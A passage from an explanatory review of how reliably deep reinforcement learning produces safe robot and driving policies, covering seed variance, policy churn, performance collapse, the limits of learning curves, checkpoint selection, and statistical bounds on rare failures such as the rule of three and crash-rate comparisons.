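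The best TD3 policy scored −204.92. The reward designed by Gu and colleagues deducts nine points per step for the error alone when the output is 100, or about 1,800 over the 200-step test. Suppose 30 of 50 runs scored −205 and 20 scored −1,800. The mean would be −843, although no policy scored near that. The usual shaded band of one standard deviation would run from −1,624 to −62, and its upper edge would be far above the best policy's score. A developer who read only "−843 ± 781" could not tell how either group of controllers performed.

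Some of the failed runs might have recovered with more training, since each had only 35,000 steps, 10,000 of them taken with random actions. Each policy was also tested in only one episode. Gu and colleagues attribute the failures to sensitivity to the network's random starting parameters. But the runs also gathered different data, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

Gu and colleagues' solution does not rely on another training run. The successful TD3 policies had learned to hold two of the three controls at the ends of their ranges. Gu and colleagues fixed those two controls there and gave the third to a conventional PID controller, which they retuned for these settings. This controller scored −203.46, as good as the best learned policy. The approach worked because the useful part of the learned policy could be reduced to two constants. Steering through a crowd can't be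 reduced to constants, so the developer of a lobby robot would have to release one of the learned policies.

For such a developer, the number of failed runs matters more than the mean. If one training run in five fails, five runs will all succeed about a third of the time, so five good results are weak evidence that training is reliable.

### Training scores and test scores

Similar results in training don't guarantee similar policies either. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trained policies to reach various goals in a small environment. The runs differed only in their seeds, but the success rates in the final evaluation ranged from about 26% to 67%. Five of the runs show how little the training scores revealed:

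| Seed | Success late in training | Success in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 53% | 67% |
| 18 | 31% | 59% |
| 7 | 68% | 53% |
| 17 | 31% | 40% |
| 3 | 37% | 30% |

Seed 7 looked best late in training but came sixth in the evaluation. Seeds 17 and 18 looked equally poor in training, but their evaluation results differed by 19 percentage points.

The spread is sometimes smaller. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) found standard deviations of only about 5 to 7 percentage points between seeds in four simulated goal-reaching environments. The algorithms learned from a fixed set of recorded data, which may explain the smaller spread, because early differences between runs can't change the data they learn from. Learning by trial and error can also be consistent. In *RLDISCOVER*, three PPO runs on a simulated hopping robot scored between 3,444 and 3,575.

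The same policy can score differently each time it is tested, and this variation is easy to mistake for a difference between seeds. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes a physical robot arm trained to imitate human demonstrations, a method that has the same problem although it is not reinforcement learning. With 100 demonstrations, one seed succeeded in six of ten attempts and another in none. With 200, the first seed succeeded three times and the second seven times. Six days later, the second seed's policy succeeded only twice, although it had not been changed. A developer who trains many policies to release the one with the best score should therefore test that policy again, because part of its score was probably luck.

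### What one update changes

Schaul and colleagues measured policy churn by comparing the network's preferred actions with those of a copy one update old. On average, the actions differed in about 9% of recorded game states for one algorithm and 6% for another with a very different design. Over the ten million updates of a typical run, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. A network that learns to recognize handwritten digits changes its answer for an average image only about ten times during all of its training.

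They then ruled out possible causes one at a time. Churn continued when they trained on data from a fixed policy, and when they used recorded returns instead of the network's own estimates as the training target. It fell sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. Near-ties between action values also contribute, since a small error can reverse their order, and an algorithm that widens these gaps had much less churn. Schaul and colleagues think the most likely cause is the combination of deep networks with noisy updates, each based on as few as 32 recorded steps.

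Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give a formula for how an update on one state affects another. If the algorithm corrects an error δ in Q(s, a) with learning rate α, the estimate for a different state and action changes by approximately

α δ ∇Q(s̄, ā) · ∇Q(s, a)

This product is zero in a table but rarely zero in a neural network. An update that corrects how the lobby robot passes a pedestrian can therefore also change how it passes a wheelchair, even though the data for that update included no wheelchairs.

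These side effects can build on each other. Unintended changes in the Q-function push the policy in a wrong direction, and unintended changes in the policy alter the returns the Q-function must predict. To limit this, Tang and Berseth draw a second batch of data at each update and penalize changes in the network's output on that batch. They report less churn and either faster learning or better final performance in games and simulated robot tasks. Larger networks also learned significantly better with this penalty.

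However, churn also helps the learner explore. Schaul and colleagues found that their agents could learn many games with no added exploration noise, but performance often collapsed when they also kept churn from affecting the agents' actions. Much less churn would be enough for exploration, since most of the benefit remained when the acting policy changed only about once every 1,000 updates. Switching off exploration noise therefore doesn't stop a robot that learns in service from trying new behaviour. Churn may even make the robot follow a new course of action for longer than random noise would, because the next action usually undoes a random one.

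Churn also limits what a safety test shows. Suppose a developer tests the lobby robot on 1,000 trips, then runs one more training update and releases the result. A 30-second trip involves 300 decisions. If the preferred action changes in 5% of the states the robot visits, an average of 15 decisions per trip will differ. Most may be choices between nearly equal actions and hardly matter, but the 1,000 trips can't show whether any of the changes affects a decision to brake. The simplest precaution is to release exactly the file that passed the test. The developer can confirm that the files match by comparing their hashes, short fingerprints computed from each file, as *GzDRL* did to establish that its checkpoints were identical.

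### Good policies that go bad

Developers usually stop training soon after the score levels off, so they rarely see the effects of further training. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* reports 30 runs that each used PPO for 50 million steps to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk under constant conditions. Average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. At ten decisions a second, a robot on this schedule would peak after three and a half days and be failing every time after 23 days. When floor friction changed every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse.

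Most of the network's neurons had become *dormant*, or almost inactive whatever the input. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had found the same build-up of dormant neurons across a variety of algorithms and tasks. A network with few active neurons has little capacity left to learn, which is one form of the loss of plasticity.

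In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots with standard settings, and performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks. Performance collapsed sooner when PPO made more passes over the same data. The collapsed policy chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state, because its last hidden layer no longer responded to the input.

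PPO's clipping should prevent such a drastic change, but it restricts each state separately. For example, if only one neuron in the last layer still works, its output might be 1 when a person is close and 2 when the floor is empty. The probability of braking starts at 0.50 in both states, so clipping with ε = 0.2 should stop it at 0.60. But an update that raises it to 0.60 near the person also raises it to 0.69 on the empty floor, because both probabilities depend on the same parameters. Clipping fails when it is most needed, as more neurons die and the states become harder to tell apart.

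Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, point to another possible cause in PPO with continuous actions. PPO usually reduces its exploration noise σ as it learns. Grieco and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average size of the gradient then grows at least as fast as 1/σ, and the *sharpness*, the steepest curvature of the training objective, at least as fast as 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the sharpness may grow a hundredfold, making a previously safe learning rate far too high. This is a problem for a robot like Andersson and Doherty's, which needs low noise to stop just short of an obstacle.

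Grieco and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what causes loss of plasticity, and that many proposed causes have counterexamples. Their explanation doesn't cover the Atari collapses, because Atari actions are discrete and have no σ. Some sudden failures may have little to do with plasticity. In simulated walking tasks with noisy sensors, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that plasticity loss was strongest very early in training and tended to cause only gradual declines. The catastrophic failures came from unstable value estimates, which noise made more likely.

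Several remedies have worked in simulation, though not everywhere. Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, tested one of the simplest, a cap on the size of the network's weights. The author of a remedy usually tests it on tasks where collapse occurs, so these results don't show how common collapse is:

| Remedy | How it works | Result |
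|---|---|---|
| Specially tuned Adam | Changes how the optimizer averages past gradients | Milder decline when the ant's floor changed, but still a large one |
| L2 regularization | Pulls all weights towards zero | Milder decline, but very small weights kept the ant from committing to good behaviour |
| Continual backpropagation | Restarts a few of the least-used neurons | The ant kept improving for all 50 million steps |
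| Feature penalty (Moalla and colleagues) | Penalizes changes inside the network between successive policies | No more collapses in two of the Atari games |
| Weight clipping (Elsayed and colleagues) | Caps weights at a multiple of their starting range | Kept improving over 30 runs in tasks where ordinary PPO declined |

A remedy can also fail on a new task. *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024) used PPO to train a simulated race car, which drove well until about 600,000 steps and suddenly became erratic. Suspecting a policy collapse, the researchers changed Adam's settings in the recommended way. The car then learned faster, but its policy also collapsed faster.

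McCutcheon and colleagues reported no collapses in 15 runs with their partial resets, but 15 runs are too few to show that collapses are rare. The result is still compatible with a collapse rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence. The comparison with other methods also depends on how a collapse is defined. If the minimum drop that counts is raised from 8,000 points to 10,000, two of the other methods have no collapses either.

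Collapse is far from universal. Moalla and colleagues saw no collapse in three of their six Atari games and one of their four robot tasks, and Elsayed and colleagues also had tasks without a collapse, which they left out of their plots. Some of these policies might have collapsed in longer runs. But the Gigaflow driving policy was still excellent after a trillion steps of PPO, so long training doesn't inevitably ruin a policy. Developers can also save checkpoints and return to an earlier one if performance drops, although this may come too late for a robot that is learning in service.

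### Freezing the policy or letting it learn

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) uses a robot that navigates a house to illustrate the choice between freezing a policy and letting it keep learning. Someone may have to retrain and retest a frozen policy each time the layout changes. A policy that keeps learning could adapt by itself, but it would change without new safety tests and expose the people in the house to churn and a possible collapse.

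A frozen policy can fail even if nobody changes its environment. In *The Cell Must Go On*, Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on a version of the online game Agar.io, in which a cell grows by absorbing smaller ones. The rules stay the same, but a larger cell moves more slowly and sees the arena at a different scale, so a successful player changes the conditions it plays in. They froze policies after 32 million and 48 million training steps and let them keep playing. Performance collapsed over time in the harder versions of the game but not in the easier ones. Continued learning did not readily solve the problem, since three methods designed to preserve plasticity also performed poorly in the full game.

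Developers can prepare a frozen policy for some changes by varying the conditions during training. *GzDRL* trained two policies to balance a pole on a simulated drone, one with fixed physical properties and one with masses, inertia and motor response times that varied by up to 10%. The second policy scored lower in training but averaged 643 points, against 440 for the first, in 1,000 test episodes with varied properties. Such training only helps with changes that the developer thought to include.

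Another option is to freeze the learned policy and let a much simpler controller adapt beneath it. Vernade and colleagues did this for their simulated cheetah, whose frozen policy had failed when they halved the damping in its joints. They trained a policy to output target joint angles instead of torques, and a low-level controller turned these angles into torques. They also built a simple model of how the joints should respond from 200,000 steps of normal running. After the damping changed, the controller adjusted how strongly it reacted to joint speed until the joints behaved like the model again. The cheetah could then run properly with its policy unchanged.

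The adaptive part is small enough for engineers to inspect, but it has no proof of stability here. The contact between feet and ground is too irregular for a linear model, so Vernade and colleagues had to modify the standard method, which then lost its usual guarantees. They also needed a very small step size to keep it stable. The approach worked because the cheetah's learned gait still suited the new conditions. If someone rearranged the furniture in the lobby, the robot would need a different route, and more accurate motor control wouldn't help.

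## Whether a learning curve can reveal final performance

A learning curve alone does not determine asymptotic performance, the level that performance would approach if training never stopped, because every real curve stops somewhere and many different continuations fit the same beginning. Andersson and Doherty thought the curve was enough to measure this level without a proof of convergence. Researchers can estimate a limit if they assume a formula for the rest of the curve, and they can test the formula by training for longer. Such predictions have held for up to about twice the original training for language models, and have been roughly right up to a hundred times further ahead for game-playing agents.

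### Two curves that agree for 40 million steps

Suppose a developer measures a robot's collisions per minute after n million training steps. Either of these formulas might describe the results:

- Curve A: 0.1 + 0.9/√n
- Curve B: n^(−0.4)

Curve A never falls below 0.1, or one collision every ten minutes, while curve B falls to zero.

| Training steps | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
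| 10 million | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 40 million | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 million | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| No end | 0.10 | 0 |

At 40 million steps, the curves differ by only 0.014 collisions per minute. The developer would have to test the policy for about 84 hours before the standard error, the typical chance error in the measured rate, fell to half this gap. At 80 million steps, the gap is twice as wide and the test would take 17 hours. At 400 million steps, it would take less than three hours. Training the policy further therefore separates the curves much better than testing the same policy for longer.

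Ruling out one curve doesn't establish the other, because other curves fit the same data. The formula 0.05 + 0.95n^(−0.44) stays within 0.02 of both curves up to 40 million steps, and its limit is 0.05. The data would also fit a policy that suddenly collapses after 40 million steps. The simulated ant had a collapse of this kind when it learned to walk and later failed in every episode.

As Abel and colleagues recall, a sequence converges to a number if, for every tolerance, there is a time after which the sequence stays within that tolerance of the number forever. A learning curve covers only a finite time, so the data alone never determine the limit. The developer has to add an assumption about the shape of the curve.

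### Tests for a plateau

The usual test is whether performance has changed by less than a set amount over a set stretch of training. *Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Grasping under Observation Uncertainties* (2025), which trains a robot to grasp objects, requires the reward to change by less than 5% over at least 1,000 steps. It reports that two policies passed, one with rewards between 100 and 150 and the other between 0 and 50. Rewards can change by far more than 5% within those ranges, so the test presumably applies to a smoothed curve. A percentage change also means little when the reward is close to zero.

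With a window of a million steps, curves A and B both start to pass a 5% test between 7 and 8 million steps, and keep passing it after that. At that point the robot still collides about 0.44 times a minute, and on curve B further training would eliminate nearly all of those collisions. Any curve that keeps slowing down like this will eventually pass a test with a fixed window.

Comparing performance before and after each doubling of training is more informative. Curve B drops by 24% with every doubling. Curve A drops by 17% between 40 and 80 million steps, but by only 6% between 1,000 and 2,000 million.

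A logarithmic time axis makes this comparison easy because it gives every doubling the same width. If the collision rate is also on a logarithmic axis, curve B is a straight line with a slope of −0.40, while curve A bends towards the horizontal. However, curve A's average slope is −0.41 between 1 and 10 million steps and still −0.33 between 10 and 40 million, so noise could easily hide the bend. The slope becomes much shallower only after 40 million steps, averaging −0.20 from there to 1,000 million.

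The training schedule can also flatten a curve. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compares methods that train a robot arm to imitate human demonstrations. One of them, ACT, used a constant learning rate. Over the second half of training, its error on unseen demonstrations changed by between −2.2% and +0.9%, less than the 4 to 7% spread between seeds. Comparing the change with the noise in this way is a reasonable test for a plateau.

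Another method, Diffusion Policy, was still improving when training stopped. Its error fell over the second half of training in all four seeds, by 4.6% with 100 demonstrations and 5.7% with 200. The paper cautions that the remaining gain may be larger than the curves suggest, because the learning rate shrank to zero by the end of the run. At a learning rate of zero, the parameters stop changing and any curve goes flat.

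### Convergence checks in statistics

Statisticians have a similar problem with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws samples from a complicated probability distribution by taking a random walk through it. Under mild conditions, theory guarantees that the walk eventually visits every region in proportion to its probability, but usually gives no practical indication of when. Statisticians therefore start several walks, called chains, from different places and compare them. A common check is the Gelman–Rubin statistic:

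R̂ = √(V/W)

W is the average variance within a chain, and V is an estimate of the overall variance that includes the differences between the chains' averages. If R̂ is well above 1, the chains still differ, so at least one of them has not run for long enough. But R̂ can be almost exactly 1 even when every chain has missed part of the distribution, which can happen if the distribution has two separate peaks and all the chains start near the same one.

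A learning curve that shows collisions steadily falling is evidence that performance has not yet converged, but a flat curve doesn't show that it has. Agreement between runs can also mislead. In Young and Sutton's small example, all the runs quickly settled on the worse of two routes.

Disagreement between training runs in reinforcement learning is less informative than disagreement between chains in Markov chain Monte Carlo. The chains should all approach the same distribution, so a difference between them shows that at least one has not converged. Two training runs may differ even though both have converged, because they can settle on different policies.

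### Estimating a limit from a formula

The best argument for measuring asymptotic performance comes from language models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained language models by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. They assumed that the pass rate R on unseen problems follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

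C is the amount of computation, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the limit. C_mid is the computation needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted this formula to the first 50,000 GPU hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000 hours. The later results closely followed the predicted curve. In three separate, shorter runs, the estimated limits varied by at most 0.015, and Khatri and colleagues suggest an error margin of 0.02.

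That margin covers the differences between runs but not the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law, A − D/C^B, on the data from the long run:

| Formula | Processor-hours used | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1,500–50,000 | 0.645 |
| Sigmoid | 5,000–50,000 | 0.645 |
| Power law | 1,500–50,000 | 1.0 |
| Power law | 5,000–50,000 | 0.74 |

They call the estimate of 1.0 clearly incorrect because the run levelled off near 0.65. The extra 50,000 hours made this much easier to judge. The two formulas become almost identical at high computation, so the different estimates come from how each fits the earlier data. The sigmoid fit also benefited from a search restricted to limits between 0.45 and 0.80, although its estimate was well inside that range.

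The method works only for training that stays stable. Khatri and colleagues' original algorithm became unstable after about 3,500 hours, and a curve that can only rise towards a limit can't predict that.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found a real counterpart to curves A and B, again with language models. They fitted both a sigmoid and a formula that rises without limit, by the same amount with every doubling of computation. Over the first 200 training steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When the researchers extended two runs to 350 steps, nearly twice the computation, a model trained on mathematics alone followed the unlimited formula more closely, while a model trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted. The unlimited formula can't hold forever, since no test score can exceed 100%, but at step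 200 little indicated which run would level off first.

Even the choice of units affected the estimated limit. For the second model's score on a programming test, the sigmoid gave a limit of 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured computation in processor-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. The model already scored 36.7% at step 200, so it had about 12 points left to gain by the first estimate and about 1 by the second.

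*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), also on language models, repeats its curve fit 100 times and plots the fits with the highest and lowest limits. It treats curve fits as a useful addition to long runs, not a substitute. A developer estimating a robot's final collision rate could repeat the fit in the same way, and should also vary the formula being fitted.

Estimates of collision rates must be much more precise than estimates of pass rates. An error of 0.02 hardly matters for a pass rate of 0.645. But if the estimated limit is 0.01 collisions per trip, the same error means the true limit could be anywhere from zero to three collisions per 100 trips.

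### Predictions for games and simulated robots

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, made predictions much further ahead. They trained agents for two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, at a range of computing budgets and used the results to predict performance at 10 and 100 times the largest budget. Average return was a poor basis for prediction, and in Craftax their formula didn't fit even the existing results well, so they used Elo ratings, a system used to rank chess players. Two agents separately play the same set of game levels, and the agent with the higher return on a level wins it.

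At ten times the computation, the predicted ratings were off by the equivalent of about 6 percentage points in win rate. At a hundred times, the error was about 11 points, and the predictions for both games were too optimistic. These forecasts are good for such long extrapolations, but each applies only to a particular computing budget. The formula adds the same number of rating points for every tenfold increase in computation, so it has no upper limit that could serve as an estimate of final performance.

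A rating is also relative, so it can show that one robot usually does better than another, but not how often either hits someone. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less informative where the rewards themselves have an important meaning.

Zheng and colleagues also found that a smooth overall trend can hide the loss of a skill. In Craftax, agents first learned to fight enemies. With more training, they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward, and stopped fighting. A robot could likewise become worse at giving way to people while its return kept rising. Zheng and colleagues think that a single scaling law may not hold for every environment.

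Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, asked how much training a chosen level of performance requires. They worked with SAC and two other algorithms, mostly on simulated robots. The data D needed to reach a given return followed

D ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α

where σ is the number of updates per recorded step, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. More updates can replace some of the data, but never the minimum D_min. Formulas fitted to cheaper runs correctly predicted the requirements of larger ones.

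This approach avoids extrapolating the return directly, but it requires a target that training can reach. Suppose the target is 0.05 collisions per minute. Curve B reaches it after about 1.8 billion steps, or 5.7 years at ten decisions a second, and curve A never reaches it. The first 40 million steps give little indication of which curve the robot is following.

Checking a prediction by training for longer takes many hours on a physical robot and can damage it. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains simulated robots with budgets fixed in advance, including 8 million steps each for a cheetah and a four-legged ant. It estimates that 8 million steps would take about 111 hours on a real robot, so doubling a run would add another 111. The simulated ant fell 17,723 times while learning a separate policy for recovering from danger.

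### Choosing the best checkpoint

A developer may not need to know the limit, because they can save checkpoints during training and release the best one. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*. They ran PPO with 30 seeds on each of seven simulated control tasks and used 500 starting positions to estimate the true performance of the policies produced during training. The current policy often performed much worse than the best one so far. On a two-legged walker, it had typically lost 44% of the best policy's advantage over the average policy.

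One study compared three ways of choosing a policy: keeping the last one, taking the one with the best recent training scores, or running short separate tests and taking the winner. The separate tests used five episodes each and added about 20% to the resources needed for training. Choosing by these tests gave a better policy than either alternative in about 66% of comparisons. When performance had dropped severely by the end of training, the tested choice was better than the last policy in every comparison that wasn't a tie. Choosing by training scores was only a little better than keeping the last policy, partly because those scores can include episodes from several earlier policies.

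The best checkpoint's score is partly luck, as is the score of the best of several seeds. Suppose a developer saves 100 checkpoints that all have a true rate of 0.24 collisions per minute and tests each for an hour. The average checkpoint will have about 14 collisions, but the luckiest will typically have about six. The developer would then report 0.10 collisions per minute, less than half the true rate. A curve of the best score so far is also misleading because it can never get worse, so it flattens out even if the policies' performance is swinging up and down.

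A fresh test of the chosen checkpoint removes the bias, provided the developer doesn't then choose again. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies language models trained on example answers instead of rewards, found that reusing the selection data can overstate the benefit of choosing. On independent data, it could not establish that the chosen checkpoints were better than the last one. It recommends fixing the choice before the final test. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), also on language models, compared each method's best checkpoint with its checkpoint at a fixed budget. The best checkpoint scored 1.98 points higher on average for the standard methods and 1.71 points higher for the paper's own. Some of that gain may be real, but a difference of that size could reverse a close comparison.

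The average score may also be the wrong basis for choosing a checkpoint when safety matters. *For SALE* (2023) judges each checkpoint by its worst result in a small number of episodes, which favours policies that perform consistently. It can end a test as soon as one result is worse than the current checkpoint's minimum. But a rare failure usually won't occur in so few episodes. For example, a policy that collides in one episode out of 30 has a 71% chance of completing ten episodes without a collision.

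### How often researchers show convergence

Many papers provide no learning curve to judge. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 influential papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, for example to defend networks or detect malware. Two reviewers independently assessed each paper. They found no demonstration of convergence in 28 papers (42%), a partial demonstration or discussion in 19 (29%), and a demonstration in the other 19. Failure to demonstrate convergence was the most common of the 11 problems they looked for. The review counted only what researchers reported, so policies in some of the 28 papers may have converged anyway.

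McFadden and colleagues trained agents to defend a simulated computer network, with 20 runs for each of four settings. After 2.5 million steps, performance had roughly levelled off under two settings and was still rising under the other two, so comparing only the scores at that point would mean comparing nearly finished agents with unfinished ones. The researchers recommend plotting performance throughout training and showing that it stabilizes before stopping. Such a plot would reveal runs that obviously ended too early, but curves A and B would both look acceptable on it.

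In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) surveyed reinforcement-learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a major machine-learning conference. They found that 91% of those with experiments evaluated performance, but didn't report how many showed convergence. A comparable survey of robotics or driving papers is hard to find. In their own experiments, Jordan, White and colleagues score the policy that an algorithm returns after a fixed number of episodes. This score measures what a given amount of training produces, and is valid whether or not the policy has converged.

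## Measuring how often a frozen policy fails

A frozen policy has a definite failure rate under given conditions, and testers can estimate it by counting failures over enough hours of testing, without knowing where training would have ended. Learning curves A and B, for example, approach different limits, but a policy frozen at 40 million steps has almost the same collision rate on both. If the policy rarely fails, however, this can take millions of kilometres of testing. Researchers have therefore developed tests that concentrate on situations where failure is likely, then correct the estimate for overrepresenting them. These tests need far fewer trials but depend on more assumptions.

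### The rule of three

Suppose the lobby robot has the same unknown probability p of a collision on every trip, whatever happened on the other trips. It then completes n trips without a collision with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does so, a tester can rule out every value of p that would have made this result very unlikely. With 5% as the threshold, the largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

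Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming complication rates of zero for new keyhole operations. They credit the formula to Hanley and restrict it to more than 30 trials. For fewer trials, a tester can solve the equation that the rule approximates.

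A lobby robot that completes 1,000 trips without a collision may still have a collision rate of 0.3% per trip, which is the upper bound at 95% confidence. At 100 trips a day, that would average one collision every three or four days. The 95% describes the reliability of the method. If the true rate were above the bound, the robot would complete 1,000 trips without a collision less than 5% of the time. The chance that this particular robot's rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

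Tests of physical robots are often much shorter. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that a robot with 20 successes in 20 trials may still fail as often as 16.8% of the time. The one-sided bound used here would be 13.9%. The survey's figure is higher because its interval is two-sided and allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

### How far a car would have to drive

For a car, distance replaces the number of trials. If crashes happen at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of driving d kilometres without one is e^(−λd), and the bound is 3/d. In their 2025 paper on self-play, Cornelisse and colleagues quote a rate for human drivers in the United States of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km. A car would have to drive 2.4 million km without a crash to show that its rate is lower.

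More recent statistics give a similar figure. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, lists 6,180,241 police-reported crashes over 3.294 trillion miles driven. That is one crash per 858,000 km, which raises the required distance to about 2.6 million km.

However, a collision between two cars counts as one crash in this total, although each of the two drivers has had a crash. A test car's record includes every crash it is involved in, so the fairer comparison is with the number of vehicles involved. NSC, the US National Safety Council, gives that number as about 10.9 million for 2024. Dividing the total distance by the number of vehicles involved gives these yardsticks:

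| Type of crash | Distance per crash | Distance per vehicle involved | Crash-free distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported | 858,000 km | 484,000 km | 1.5 million km |
| Non-fatal injury | 3.2 million km | 1.7 million km | 5.2 million km |
| Fatal | 146 million km | 95 million km | 286 million km |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 40 km/h would cover the first distance in about 15 days and the last in about eight years. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for deaths per mile and got 275 million miles, or 12.5 years for such a fleet. They concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

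The choice of human crash rate for comparison can matter more than the statistics. Cornelisse and colleagues also quote a rate of one crash per 24,800 km for San Francisco, and a car would need only 74,400 crash-free kilometres to show that it does better. City driving is harder, and sources may also differ in what they count as a crash. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) lists differences in roads, vehicle age and the definition of a crash as reasons why national rates often don't suit comparisons with automated cars. Kalra and Paddock also cite an estimate that 60% of crashes are not reported to the police, but a test car's computer would record such crashes too.

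An average over all drivers is also a lenient standard in one respect, because it includes alcohol-impaired driving, to which NHTSA attributes 30% of the traffic deaths in 2024. Some comparisons instead use human rates from the same areas, as Waymo does for the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. Most companies can't be compared this way. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a crash rate requires the distance driven, which is available for only a few operators.

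### What one crash does to the bound

If the test car has one crash, the tester has to find the rate at which one crash or none would have a 5% probability. With m as the expected number of crashes, the equation is e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05, and its solution is about 4.74 instead of 3. A crash during a test of 2.4 million km therefore weakens the bound from one per 800,000 km to one per 506,000 km. The distance needed to get back to one per 800,000 km grows with each crash:

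| Crashes in the test | Expected number at the bound | Total distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.4 million km |
| 1 | 4.74 | 3.8 million km |
| 2 | 6.30 | 5.0 million km |
| 3 | 7.75 | 6.2 million km |

The developer has to choose the length of the test in advance. A car that crashes exactly as often as the limit allows has a 5% chance of passing the first test by luck. If the developer extends the test to 3.8 million km after a single crash, the total chance of passing rises to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it again. Sequential tests, which allow testers to stop early, have stricter rules that account for these extra chances to pass. *Physical AI* cites a sequential test that compares robot policies with up to 32% fewer trials.

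A short test also rejects many good policies. A car that crashes half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of driving 2.4 million km without a crash, and one that crashes a tenth as often as the limit still fails about a quarter of the time. Estimating the crash rate takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a failure rate to within 20% of its true value requires about 96 failures. For road deaths, the fleet of 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

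*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) simulated accidents at intersections and found that raising the driving policy's failure rate from one in a million to one in 100,000 increased the probability of a minor accident over 9,100 hours from about 0.1% to 1.2%. According to the paper, a failure rate of one in a million may be very hard to demonstrate for something as complex as a driving policy. By the rule of three, it would take three million independent trials without a failure.

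### A humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes

Long tests are easier to run in simulation, but they can still take more computation than training did. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with two kinds of policy, training five of each. One kind drove a simulated race car round randomly generated tracks and failed if the car touched a wall. The other kept a simulated humanoid standing, starting from a random upright pose, and failed if the humanoid's head dropped below 70 cm.

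After somewhat less than 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall needs three times 110,000, or 330,000, random episodes, which is more than the training took. In a more usual test of a few thousand episodes, the policy would almost certainly not fall at all.

Uesato and colleagues wanted to choose starting conditions that were likely to cause a failure. The finished policy failed too rarely to provide examples for a second network that would predict failures, so they trained that network on episodes already recorded during the policy's training, when it was weaker. The network learned to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition, how far training had progressed, and how much exploration noise was in use. Testers could then estimate the finished policy's probability of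 failure by setting the training progress to its final value and the noise to zero.

To find a failure, they drew 10,000 random poses and ran one episode from the pose for which the network predicted the highest risk. They repeated this until the humanoid fell. The typical search took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. For the car, they compared 1,000 tracks at each search step, and the typical search took five episodes instead of 1,000.

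A failure found this way doesn't reveal how often the policy fails, because the test contains far too many risky poses. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each result:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ = P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if episode i ended in a failure and 0 otherwise, P(xᵢ) is the probability of its starting condition in normal operation, and Q(xᵢ) is the probability of that condition in the test.

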